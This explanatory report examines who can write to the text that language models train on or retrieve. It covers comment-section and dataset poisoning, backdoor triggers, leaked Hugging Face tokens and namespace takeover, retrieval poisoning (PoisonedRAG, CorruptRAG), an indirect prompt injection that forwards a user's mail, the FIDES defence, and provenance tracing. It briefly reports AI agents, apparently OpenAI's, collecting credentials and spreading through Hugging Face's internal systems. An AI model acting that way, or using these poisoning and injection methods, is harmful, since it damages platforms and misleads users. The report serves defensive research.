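This correction is rough because the two counts come from different samples. The count of open forms used 100 of Common Crawl's archive files and found 372,883 pages with comments. The main estimate used 200 files but only 181,857 pages in all, and 3.4% of those is about 6,200. The samples were clearly drawn differently, and nobody knows how many of the 6,200 pages had open forms.

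An attacker who is willing to register accounts can reach more than 0.03%, but spam filters and moderators lower that figure. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own default installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. They did not post to live websites because this could have harmed the sites and their users. So the share of poisoned comments that real sites would publish, and leave up until a crawler arrived, is unknown. If it were one in ten, the 0.03% would become 0.003%.

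The comparison with Wikipedia has two other problems. First, 0.13% is a share of the pages that go into the filters, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents in Dolma 3. Filtering removes most pages, so any poison that survives makes up a larger share of what is left. If one crawled page in ten survived, surviving poison from 0.03% of crawled pages would be 0.3% of the finished corpus. Second, no attacker can rewrite all of Wikipedia. Even if an attacker edited every article, frontrunning with a 6.5% success rate would reach only about 0.004% of Dolma 3's documents.

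Comments therefore probably give an attacker access to more documents than Wikipedia does, though the published comparison doesn't establish this. The difference hardly matters for a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents, because even 0.003% of a billion-page crawl is 30,000 pages. It matters more for attacks that depend on the share of training data that is poisoned, such as an attempt to change a model's answers about a widely discussed subject.

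### What happens to a comment after it gets in

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned pages by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia.

| Type of poison | Pages on which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the trigger |
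| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |

The paraphrasing removed nearly everything that looked artificial and kept most of the opinions. It would probably have disabled the gibberish backdoor that needed only 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' more dangerous backdoor was triggered by a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests. A trigger like that might survive paraphrasing better, but the test included only artificial triggers.

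The researchers then trained models on the kind of poison that survived best. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, mixed 40 per pair of companies into the training text, and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often the model assigned a higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

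| Stage | No poison | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% (+11.2 points) | 71.5% (+19.0) |
| After instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% (+2.3) | 54.0% (+2.6) |

*Instruction tuning*, the part of post-training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers, removed most of the effect when the examples were clean. The remaining effect hardly depended on the amount of poison, and some of it may be chance, since there were only 20 test items per pair of companies. These scores come from poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which would look odd in a comment section. When the team used plain sentences without labels, as a real commenter might, the effect after tuning was −0.3 points.

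However, Zhang and colleagues found that a similar preference survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, at the same 0.1% rate. The two teams used different tuning data, which may explain the disagreement. There is currently better evidence that comments can get into a corpus than that they can change a finished chatbot.

### Advertisers

Many people can write to web pages through advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found that almost nothing advertisers write reaches the text of a crawl. Anyone with a little money can put words on thousands of websites through automated advertising exchanges, and the site owners do not approve each advertisement.

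A page's stored code usually contains only an empty slot for the advertisement and a script that auctions the slot when a reader opens the page. Common Crawl saves the page before the auction. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement.

Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most of the slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame displaying content from another website, which browsers keep separate from the page's own text for security reasons. Another 5.6% contained text that no advertiser had written. About two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google generates when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray code.

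Advertisers are kept out of the training data only because of how the industry delivers advertisements. The result does not cover sponsored articles, which publishers place among their own text and which a crawler would copy like any other article. Graf and colleagues excluded them because the publisher approves each one, so an attacker could not easily buy many. An attacker might still be able to afford a few on one obscure subject.

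### People with access to a dataset repository

Developers also download ready-made datasets, and many get them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts 1.5 million public datasets by its own count. Each dataset there belongs to a user or an organisation. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, every member of an organisation can contribute to its repositories unless administrators assign roles that restrict this. Programs log in with *tokens*, strings of characters that work like passwords, so a dataset's writer population includes anyone who finds a token with permission to write to it.

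In November 2023, Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for strings in the form of Hugging Face API tokens, then used Hugging Face's own systems to check whether each one worked. He found 1,681 valid tokens (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado 2023). Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, in 77 cases to an organisation's repositories. The tokens gave him write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

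These are the company's own numbers, and it sells security products. The trade press, including SecurityWeek, repeated them without checking them independently. But Lanyado shows that he could create an empty repository inside the account where Meta publishes its Llama models, and many of the organisations he warned, including Meta, cancelled their tokens the same day. He doesn't report changing any dataset.

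Hugging Face has since closed part of this gap. In 2024, after a separate intrusion, it removed the tokens that belonged to whole organisations and expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens (Dataconomy, 2024). Lanyado's numbers predate those changes.

An outsider may also be able to take over a dataset's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Software that requests a model by its old name then receives whatever the new owner has uploaded. The takeover is harder to notice if the original owner first moved the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the software keeps working. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the software receives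 the stranger's files.

The two researchers registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed, uploaded models with hidden code, and gained access to the machines that ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could claim. Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their use. In their September 2025 report, the researchers wrote that the risk still existed.

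They demonstrated this with models, not datasets. *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*, Zitnik Lab's copy of Hugging Face's software library, shows that Hugging Face identifies both by account name and repository name, so the same takeover would probably work for a dataset. This is much like buying a lapsed domain, except that the name is free. The remedy is similar too. A developer can request one exact version of a repository by its identifier, which a later owner's files will not match.

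Someone who breaks into the platform itself could gain write access to every dataset on it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack in July 2026 that began with the upload of a malicious dataset. When Hugging Face's systems processed it, the dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. AI agents then collected passwords and keys, spread to several internal systems over a weekend, and reached a limited set of internal datasets. OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own.

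Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public datasets. In a personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds that the company found no unauthorised change in the software it distributes, but warns that this does not prove the attackers lacked write access.

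## Who can write to the documents a system retrieves when it answers?

Anyone who can change the documents a system retrieves may be able to change its answers without changing its training data. The usual way to look up documents is *retrieval-augmented generation*, which recent chatbots use to search the web, as Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*.

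### How a stranger's text gets into an answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out how this works when the documents are in a database:

1. A program called an encoder turns each text in the database into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The stored lists form an index.
2. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns the question into a list of numbers too.
3. The system scores each text by how close its numbers are to the question's, and picks the *k* texts with the highest scores.
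4. The system puts those texts into the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer.

For a question Q and a text T, the score is

S(Q, T) = Sim( f(Q), g(T) )

where f and g are the two encoders and Sim measures how similar their outputs are. Web search engines also use other signals, such as how many sites link to a page.

A writer's text enters at the first step, but it affects an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then believes it or obeys it. The chance of changing an answer is therefore

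P(the system retrieves the text) × P(the text changes the answer, once retrieved)

These two aims can conflict. A text that simply repeats the question would match it very well but would contain no answer.

Poisoning a retrieval corpus is much quicker than poisoning training data, because a text can change an answer as soon as it is indexed, without retraining. One text may be enough. The effect ends when the text leaves the index, unless someone has copied it elsewhere. But a system that searches a snapshot of a wiki will keep retrieving a vandal's sentence until the system's owner updates the snapshot, even if editors have removed the sentence from the wiki.

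### How many texts an attacker needs

Zou and colleagues chose a set of questions and a false answer to each, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. They then wrote texts supporting the false answers and added them to the database. In one test, the database held 2,681,468 genuine texts and they added five per question, or about two for every million genuine texts. The system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. The simulated attacker could not see the database or query the encoders or the language model.

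These results are from 2024, with models as old as GPT-4. The researchers put the texts straight into the database, but a real attacker would first have to get them there. Zou and colleagues suggest an attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or, for a company's private files, being an insider.

They also tested defences, including paraphrasing and a filter that looks for text with unusual perplexity, and found them insufficient. The filter probably struggled because the poisoned texts were meaningful prose. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes a defence that looks for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activity as it answers. A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't see that activity.

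A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), points out an important limit. According to its authors, the 2024 attack works only when the poisoned texts outnumber those that give the correct answer among the texts the system retrieves. If *p* of the retrieved texts are poisoned and *c* are correct, the attacker needs

p > c

The millions of other texts in the database don't matter if the system doesn't retrieve them. If it retrieves five texts that all discuss the question, the attacker needs to have written three of them, but one is enough if nobody else has written about the question. This is only a rough rule, since a model may give some texts more weight than others. The paper also introduces an attack called CorruptRAG and compares it with four earlier ones on three datasets. One version of CorruptRAG presents the false claim as general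 knowledge, so that it also affects related questions.

### Anyone who can publish a page that ranks

When a system searches the open web, anyone can add to the documents it retrieves by publishing a page that the search engine ranks highly enough. On a topic that nobody else has covered, almost anyone with a website can do this.

As a test in 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He cited a South Dakota contest that never took place and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat them as fact, according to Futurism. Other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a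 line saying it was not satire, which seemed to work.

This is mostly Germain's own account, but his interviewer checked a similar case on the spot. He had also published a page about fictional traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When she searched for the topic, Google's AI summary described two of the officers by name.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes the graph of Google searches for hot-dog-eating journalists before the test as a flat line. This lack of interest made it easy for one page to dominate. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris, and failed. Germain thinks she failed mainly because several other pages now named him as the champion, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false. This fits the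 rule that poisoned texts have to outnumber the other texts, although the other texts in this case were also wrong.

Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Germain doesn't name the study, so the number is hard to check.

### A disease that began on a blog

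Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers that nobody has peer-reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The name of the preprints' lead author translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot still called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini and ChatGPT also treated it as real.

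The dates suggest that Copilot retrieved the text, although Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly by training data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says that she planned the experiment around Common Crawl, which AI developers use for training. But the first blog post went up in the middle of March, and a developer could hardly have crawled it, filtered it, and trained and released a model in the few weeks before Copilot's answer. The first preprint appeared only on 26 April and the second in May, so the blog posts may have mattered more at first than the scientific-looking papers. Chatbots that suggested the disease a year later could have got it through training or retrieval.

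When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids to the chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned screens. A lot of genuine text exists about pink eyelids, but only her team had written about bixonimania.

A peer-reviewed journal then published an article that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström says the article made chatbots more likely to treat bixonimania as real. The journal retracted it in March 2026. Under the low-water-mark rule, the claim would have kept the preprint's low class, but a search engine that ranks pages by their publisher's standing would have ranked it higher.

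### The dispute over the Pravda network

Both tests were stunts meant to expose a weakness. The Pravda network is a much larger operation with a political purpose, and researchers disagree about how much it has affected chatbots.

The network has about 150 websites. They mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, cites this figure in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Few people seem to read the sites, one of which had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI systems instead, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

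In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their responses, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). In October, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure in a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025).

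| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Published March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2) |
| Prompts | Based on 15 false stories from the network | 5 adapted from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on very specific claims from the network's articles |
| Responses that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |

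Alyukov and colleagues entered each prompt into four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. They accuse NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, not publishing all its prompts, and counting some answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation.

The choice of stories cannot explain the whole difference. NewsGuard's five prompts produced 160 (5 × 32) of the 416 responses. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those prompts, the rate for them would have been only 13%. The rest of the gap must come from the other stories, the wording, the scoring, the additional chatbots, or changes companies made in the seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. Without NewsGuard's full set of prompts, outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

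The reply also counted how often the chatbots cited the network's websites. They did so in 34 responses, or 8%.

| Type of prompt | Responses | Responses that cited the network |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to *data voids*, topics with little reliable coverage. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, citations to it would have appeared for all kinds of prompts. Instead, the chatbots cited the network when hardly anyone else had written about the subject.

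This is good evidence that the network has little influence on well-covered topics, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone who deliberately filled data voids with false stories would produce the same pattern. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research that found hostile states may be doing this. Lawfare describes how false stories can fill such gaps once enough fringe websites have repeated them. The reply itself accepts that people may create some data voids artificially.

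The two sides also use "grooming" differently. In the reply, it mainly means getting false claims into training data. But the passage Meduza quotes from NewsGuard's report is about "retrieved data", and Sadeghi, who co-wrote the report, has since described grooming as making low-credibility content part of what AI systems retrieve. If a claim surfaces only when a chatbot searches the web for an obscure topic, that is evidence of grooming by Sadeghi's definition but evidence against it by the reply's.

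Based on the reply's numbers, most of the false answers also appear not to have come directly from the network's websites. Only four of the 21 used a link to the network to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, while Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers. Gemini may have found the claims on other websites, learned them in training, or agreed with a leading question. An audit that counts only repeated claims can't separate these causes.

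All the prompts were in English, though the network publishes in dozens of languages. Languages with less reliable news coverage probably have more data voids, so the 5% figure may not apply to them.

The dispute matters less than it seems for classifying sources, because a system that searches the open web gives the few people who write about a topic a great deal of control over the answer, whether the data void arose by accident or a propagandist went looking for it. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could warn users about queries with few reliable results and pass the warning on to chatbots.

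### Who can write to a company's own files

In most companies, outsiders can write to internal documents, though a company that lets its assistant search only those documents may assume that only employees can.

| Source | Employees who can write to it | Outsiders who can often write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The owner and any colleague | Anyone who knows the address |
| Calendar | The owner and any colleague | Anyone who can send an invitation |
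| Support tickets | Support staff | Any customer, often through a public form |
| Shared drive | Everyone with permission to edit | Partners with an editing link |
| Chat | Members of the channel | Guests, partner companies and connected apps |

The permissions on a shared drive also may not show who wrote a document. If an employee uploads a supplier's contract, the access list shows only employees, but the supplier wrote the text. Likewise, when someone pastes a web page into a chat, the text comes from whoever wrote the page.

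Different people can control different parts of one document. The sender of an email writes the subject and body, but the mail system may add the time. A standard called DMARC lets mail servers check that the sender's address is genuine, so an assistant could rely on a message's sender address without relying on its contents.

An attacker can plant instructions, as well as false information, in a document that a system retrieves. Planting instructions this way is called *indirect prompt injection*. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the newest message in the mailbox to an attacker. The attacker only needs to be able to email the company.

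### A label that travels with the text

The same paper describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that uses labels to track untrusted text. When the assistant reads an email or a web page, FIDES attaches a label to each field, such as the subject or the body. In their experiments, the researchers used only two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted", instead of lists of possible writers.

Under the low-water-mark rule, once untrusted text is in the model's input, everything the model writes next is also labelled untrusted. Before any action with serious consequences, such as making a payment, a separate program checks the label and blocks the action if untrusted text could have influenced the decision. The program applies a fixed rule, so a cleverly worded email can't change the result.

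With this rule alone, one email from a stranger would stop the assistant from doing much else. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The assistant fetches the emails, but FIDES stores the untrusted parts under placeholder names, and the main model sees only the names.
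2. A second model, which cannot take any actions, reads the emails and answers only yes or no to whether there is a request.
3. The main model sees this answer. If it is yes, it asks the second model to extract the date, time and participants, and FIDES stores those under another name.
4. The main model creates the event by referring to that name, without reading the details.

An untrusted email still influences the decision, but only through one yes-or-no answer, which is too little to carry instructions. A company can choose to allow this influence. Whoever wrote the email could put a false meeting in the calendar but couldn't make the assistant forward the user's mail. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this use of two models comes from a 2023 proposal by Willison, and another system called CaMeL also uses it.

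The rules can also differ for each part of an action. For example, FIDES can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient come from trusted text, but allow the body to include text from a web search.

FIDES does not stop false text from reaching the user, because it treats an answer to the user as an action without consequences and does not apply its checks to it. An email could still trick the second model into writing an empty summary, and a page about hot-dog-eating journalists would still get through. A stricter rule could also require the content of an action to be trusted, but then the assistant could pass on almost nothing from the web. A system could instead show users the label with the answer, for example by telling them that an outsider wrote the only document it relied on. The FIDES experiments did not test this.

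### What the labels cost

The researchers tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks, in which text the assistant reads is meant to make it do something else. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed without attacks, and how many attacks succeeded in a separate test. The averages give each setting equal weight.

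| Version | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary assistant with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

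The checks stopped every attack, with or without the rest of FIDES. Hiding the untrusted text raised the average task completion rate from 41.9% to 50.0%, the improvement the paper emphasises. But the unprotected assistant averaged 84.3%, so a company that switched from one to FIDES would lose about two-fifths of the tasks its assistant can complete.

A better model reduces the loss. With o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 handled the placeholder names better. According to the paper's introduction, hiding text lowers usefulness by only 6.3% when the checks are off. With GPT-4o the difference was 23.7 percentage points, so the smaller figure may come from o1. Both models are old, and current ones may lose less.

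Some of the loss will remain however good the model is. Many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. The checks are supposed to prevent this if a stranger could have written the file. A company that wants such payments made needs someone to approve them or a reason to trust the file.

The zeros in the last column are the results after a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers removed cases where the checks had blocked the action, the rules allowed it, or the attack had changed some text without changing what the assistant did.

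They also decided which text to distrust by looking at the attacks in the benchmark. If any attack used a field, such as the body of an email, they labelled that field untrusted everywhere. The experiment therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right. A company has no list of future attacks, so it has to base its labels on who can write to each source. If it wrongly trusts a field that outsiders can fill in, the checks will let the outsiders' instructions through.

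## How can the origin of a corpus be traced?

To classify a document by who could have written it, an organisation first has to find out where it came from. This is easiest if someone kept a record when collecting the data. Otherwise, the organisation can search the corpus for a piece of text, or use the trained model to estimate which documents influenced an answer. All of these methods are better at identifying a text's source than its author.

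### Records made during collection

| Record | What it shows about the location | What it shows about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Address and time of capture | Where the text was, and when | On a wiki, the accounts that had edited the page; elsewhere, at best the domain's owner |
| Crawl archive | The same, plus what the server sent | Any name that appeared on the page |
| Cryptographic hash | Nothing | Nothing |
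| Signed revision | Nothing, unless the signed data includes the address | Whose key signed each change |
| Append-only log | The addresses the collector entered, in order | Who made the entries, usually not the author |
| Lineage graph | Every earlier file that went into the text | Who processed the data, and the author if someone recorded one |

The time of capture matters as much as the address. On a wiki, the two together identify one revision, and the public history lists every edit up to that point. On an ordinary website, the address alone doesn't establish who owned the site at the time of capture, because the domain may have changed owners since.

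A *lineage graph* also covers what happened to the data after capture. *PROV-XML* (Moreau, 2013), a draft from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and people. In a lineage graph, each file is a point, and arrows lead back to the process that made it and the files that process used. Anyone with a complete graph can find a document's class by applying the low-water-mark rule. If the graph leaves out a source, the result may be too high but never too low.

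### What a hash proves

Hashes can protect a dataset against later changes to web content, but they are much less useful for finding out where the content came from. A matching hash covers only the time since the collector computed it, as a vandalised wiki article shows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | A vandal adds a false death to the article |
| 09:10 | A crawler copies the article |
| 09:11 | The collector hashes the copy |
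| 09:30 | Editors remove the false death |

A year later, the copy still matches its hash, which proves that nobody has altered it since 09:11. But the vandal had already altered the article by then, and the corrected article would fail the check. A hash doesn't identify an author either, because the same text produces the same hash whoever writes it.

### Signatures and logs

A *digital signature* connects a file to whoever holds a secret key. The signer uses the key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who changes it sign the new revision. An organisation that does this from the start can attach a name to every change.

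Signing works for a company's own files, but web pages rarely carry their authors' signatures. For most web text, the collector signs first, and that signature covers only what happens after collection. A signature also identifies a key rather than a person, so anyone who steals the key can produce valid signatures. Similarly, anyone who found one of the Hugging Face tokens that Lanyado collected could have acted as its owner.

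An *append-only log* lets people add entries but not change old ones. A common design puts the hash of the previous entry into each new one. If eₙ is the nth entry,

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone rewrites entry 5, h₅ and every later hash change, and anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can detect the edit. Someone who controls the only copy of the log could recalculate all of those hashes, so the log also needs signatures or outside copies.

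The NSA recommends a signed log of this kind for provenance, in which even a cropped or resized image gets a new entry. It also accepts that organisations sometimes need to delete old material. A log that stores only hashes, with the data kept elsewhere, would let them delete the data without changing the log.

### One comment, from crawl to training batch

Suppose a visitor using the name Heron77 recommends a brand of glue in a comment on a boat-repair blog. The table shows how the comment gets into a model's training data, assuming the developer keeps careful records.

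| Step | Record left | What remains of the author |
|---|---|---|
| Heron77 posts the comment | The blog's database stores the account, its email address and its internet address | Everything, but only the blog's owner can see it |
| A crawler saves the page | Web address, time, page code and a hash | The name "Heron77" beside the comment |
| Software extracts the plain text | Document number, link to the crawl record and a new hash | Often nothing, because the software drops the name or runs it into the text |
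| Filters score the page and remove duplicates | Scores, filter versions and the addresses of removed copies | Nothing |
| Software turns the text into tokens and joins it to other documents in a long sequence | Sequence number and the document's position in it | Nothing |
| The model trains on a batch of 1,024 sequences | Training step and the numbers of the sequences in it | Nothing |

The author's identity is lost because the blog doesn't publish the email address and extraction usually removes the pseudonym. An investigator who starts from the batch can follow the links back to the crawl archive and find the name "Heron77" there, but would have to ask the blog's owner whose account it was, if the blog still exists.

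If the developer failed to keep a link at any step, the corpus can't be traced back past that step. At 200 bytes each, the links for a billion documents would take up 200 gigabytes, which is small compared with the text.

Removing duplicates can make the record of a corpus's sources misleading. If the same text appears at several addresses and the software keeps the copy from a respected newspaper, the record shows the newspaper as the source. This could have happened with Ben Black's joke about roundabouts. The record should therefore list every address where the text appeared.

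The collector can usually record who is able to write to a page, even without knowing who wrote it. For example, when the crawler saves a blog page, the page's code may show that anyone can comment without an account. The collector could store this with the page's address and keep it through the last step of processing.

### What the metadata formats record

A *metadata format* specifies which facts about a dataset its maker should record, in a form that software can read. Two examples are Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, and the Data Provenance Standards, from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. A third, CycloneDX, is a format for a *bill of materials*, an inventory of a piece of software's parts, and can also describe models and datasets.

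| | Croissant | Data Provenance Standards | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 1.1, January 2026 | 1.0.0, July 2024, with a new draft from May 2026 | 1.7, an Ecma standard since December 2025 |
| Origin | Earlier datasets, the process that made the data, and whom to credit | Where the data comes from and how it came about | Suppliers and the steps that produced each part |
| Changes | An optional SHA-256 hash for each file | Integrity is one of the draft's aims | Optional hashes and signatures |
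| Use | A required licence and optional conditions | Suitability for a purpose | Licences |
| Closest to "who can modify the source" | Whom to credit for the data | Origin and lineage | The dataset's owners, stewards and custodians |

None of the three appears to have a field for who can modify a source. Their provenance fields mostly cover what happened to the data.

MLCommons (2026) announced that version 1.1 of its Croissant format adds provenance for "complete data lineage". In an example from MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), the record for a file from a web crawl gives the file's address and the date of the crawl, and credits the file to the Common Crawl Foundation. The lineage therefore ends with the organisation that copied the page. According to the Open Data Institute, Common Crawl is now adopting Croissant, so records like this may become common.

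Another example in the specification attaches the identity, age and gender of a human annotator to each label in a dataset. The format could record the same details about authors, but web crawlers rarely have them.

Croissant's hashes are also weakest for the sources that change most. MLCommons recommends leaving out the hash for any file its maker still expects to update, because the check would fail after each update. The first example in the specification fills the SHA-256 field with 32-character values, although a hexadecimal SHA-256 hash has 64 characters. Software that checked the example's files against those values would reject them.

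The Data Provenance Standards are harder to compare because the standards body OASIS has taken over their development and published a draft (OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026)). Nineteen of the alliance's affiliates, including IBM, Mastercard and Walmart, wrote version 1.0.0, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IBM describes the standards as metadata about where data comes from, how it was created and what it is suitable for. The OASIS draft, open for comment until 12 June, is meant to track the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data. An organisation could record all four and still not know that strangers could write to a source.

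Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) comes closest to having a field for write access. It lets a dataset's maker name data owners, who deal with risk and decide on appropriate access, but it doesn't list who has that access. Version 1.7 also added "citations", which identify who supplied the information in a given field of the record, not who wrote the data. For example, a citation could show that a vendor's sales department filled in the origin of a dataset.

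Anyone can record who may write to a source by adding an entry in CycloneDX or Croissant. CycloneDX accepts free-form name-and-value pairs for information the standard doesn't cover, as Ecma International explains, and Croissant accepts terms from outside vocabularies. A developer could enter "anyone may edit, editors review afterwards" for a wiki. Other organisations' software could not process the entry correctly until those organisations agreed on the wording.

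OWASP, the non-profit behind CycloneDX, expects to release version 2.0 this autumn. The new version will attach evidence and a confidence level to each claim, and let a supplier and an independent auditor make contradictory claims in the same document. This would be useful for recording write access, because a source's owner may underestimate how many people can change it.

### Searching a corpus for exact text

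Without good records, an investigator with a copy of the corpus can search it for a suspicious sentence. Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take too long, so a method called infini-gram uses a *suffix array*. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the five-word corpus "the bees power the chips", it looks like this:

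| Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|
| 2 | bees power the chips |
| 5 | chips |
| 3 | power the chips |
| 1 | the bees power the chips |
| 4 | the chips |

To find "the chips", a program checks the middle of the list, keeps the half that must contain the phrase, and repeats. Each step halves the list, so searching N positions takes about log₂ N steps, or about 40 for a trillion tokens. The main drawback is storage. Each position in a corpus of that size takes five bytes, so the list alone takes up 5 terabytes.

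*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method to trace a model's answers through trillions of training tokens. It looks for the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the corpus. It then retrieves the documents that contain these stretches and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

Small changes to the text can defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with renamed variables. The test measured how near the top of the results the true source appeared. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method, HST. Each renamed variable broke the match into shorter pieces that many documents shared. OLMoTrace did better than HST on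 snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

Text that a developer paraphrased before training causes the same difficulty. A search of the training corpus will find the paraphrase, but it will lead to the original page only if the developer kept the link between the two.

Exact search works best for unusual words. For example, searching Microsoft's training data for "bixonimania" would show whether Copilot's model could have learned the invented disease in training or must have retrieved it. This requires access to the corpus, and most developers of commercial chatbots don't publish theirs. A match shows that the text was in the corpus, but not that it affected the answer. If a thousand pages contain the same sentence, the search also doesn't show which author wrote it first.

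### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

*Data attribution* tries to measure influence directly, even if the answer and the document have no words in common. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), compares *gradients*. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, that shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's prediction of a given text. If the gradients of a training document and a question with its answer point in similar directions, training on the document should help with the answer. In simplified form, the score for document d and query q is

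s(q, d) = g(q) · g(d) / ( |g(q)| |g(d)| )

where g is the gradient, after some corrections. A full gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters contains 8 billion numbers, so TrackStar compresses each one before storing it.

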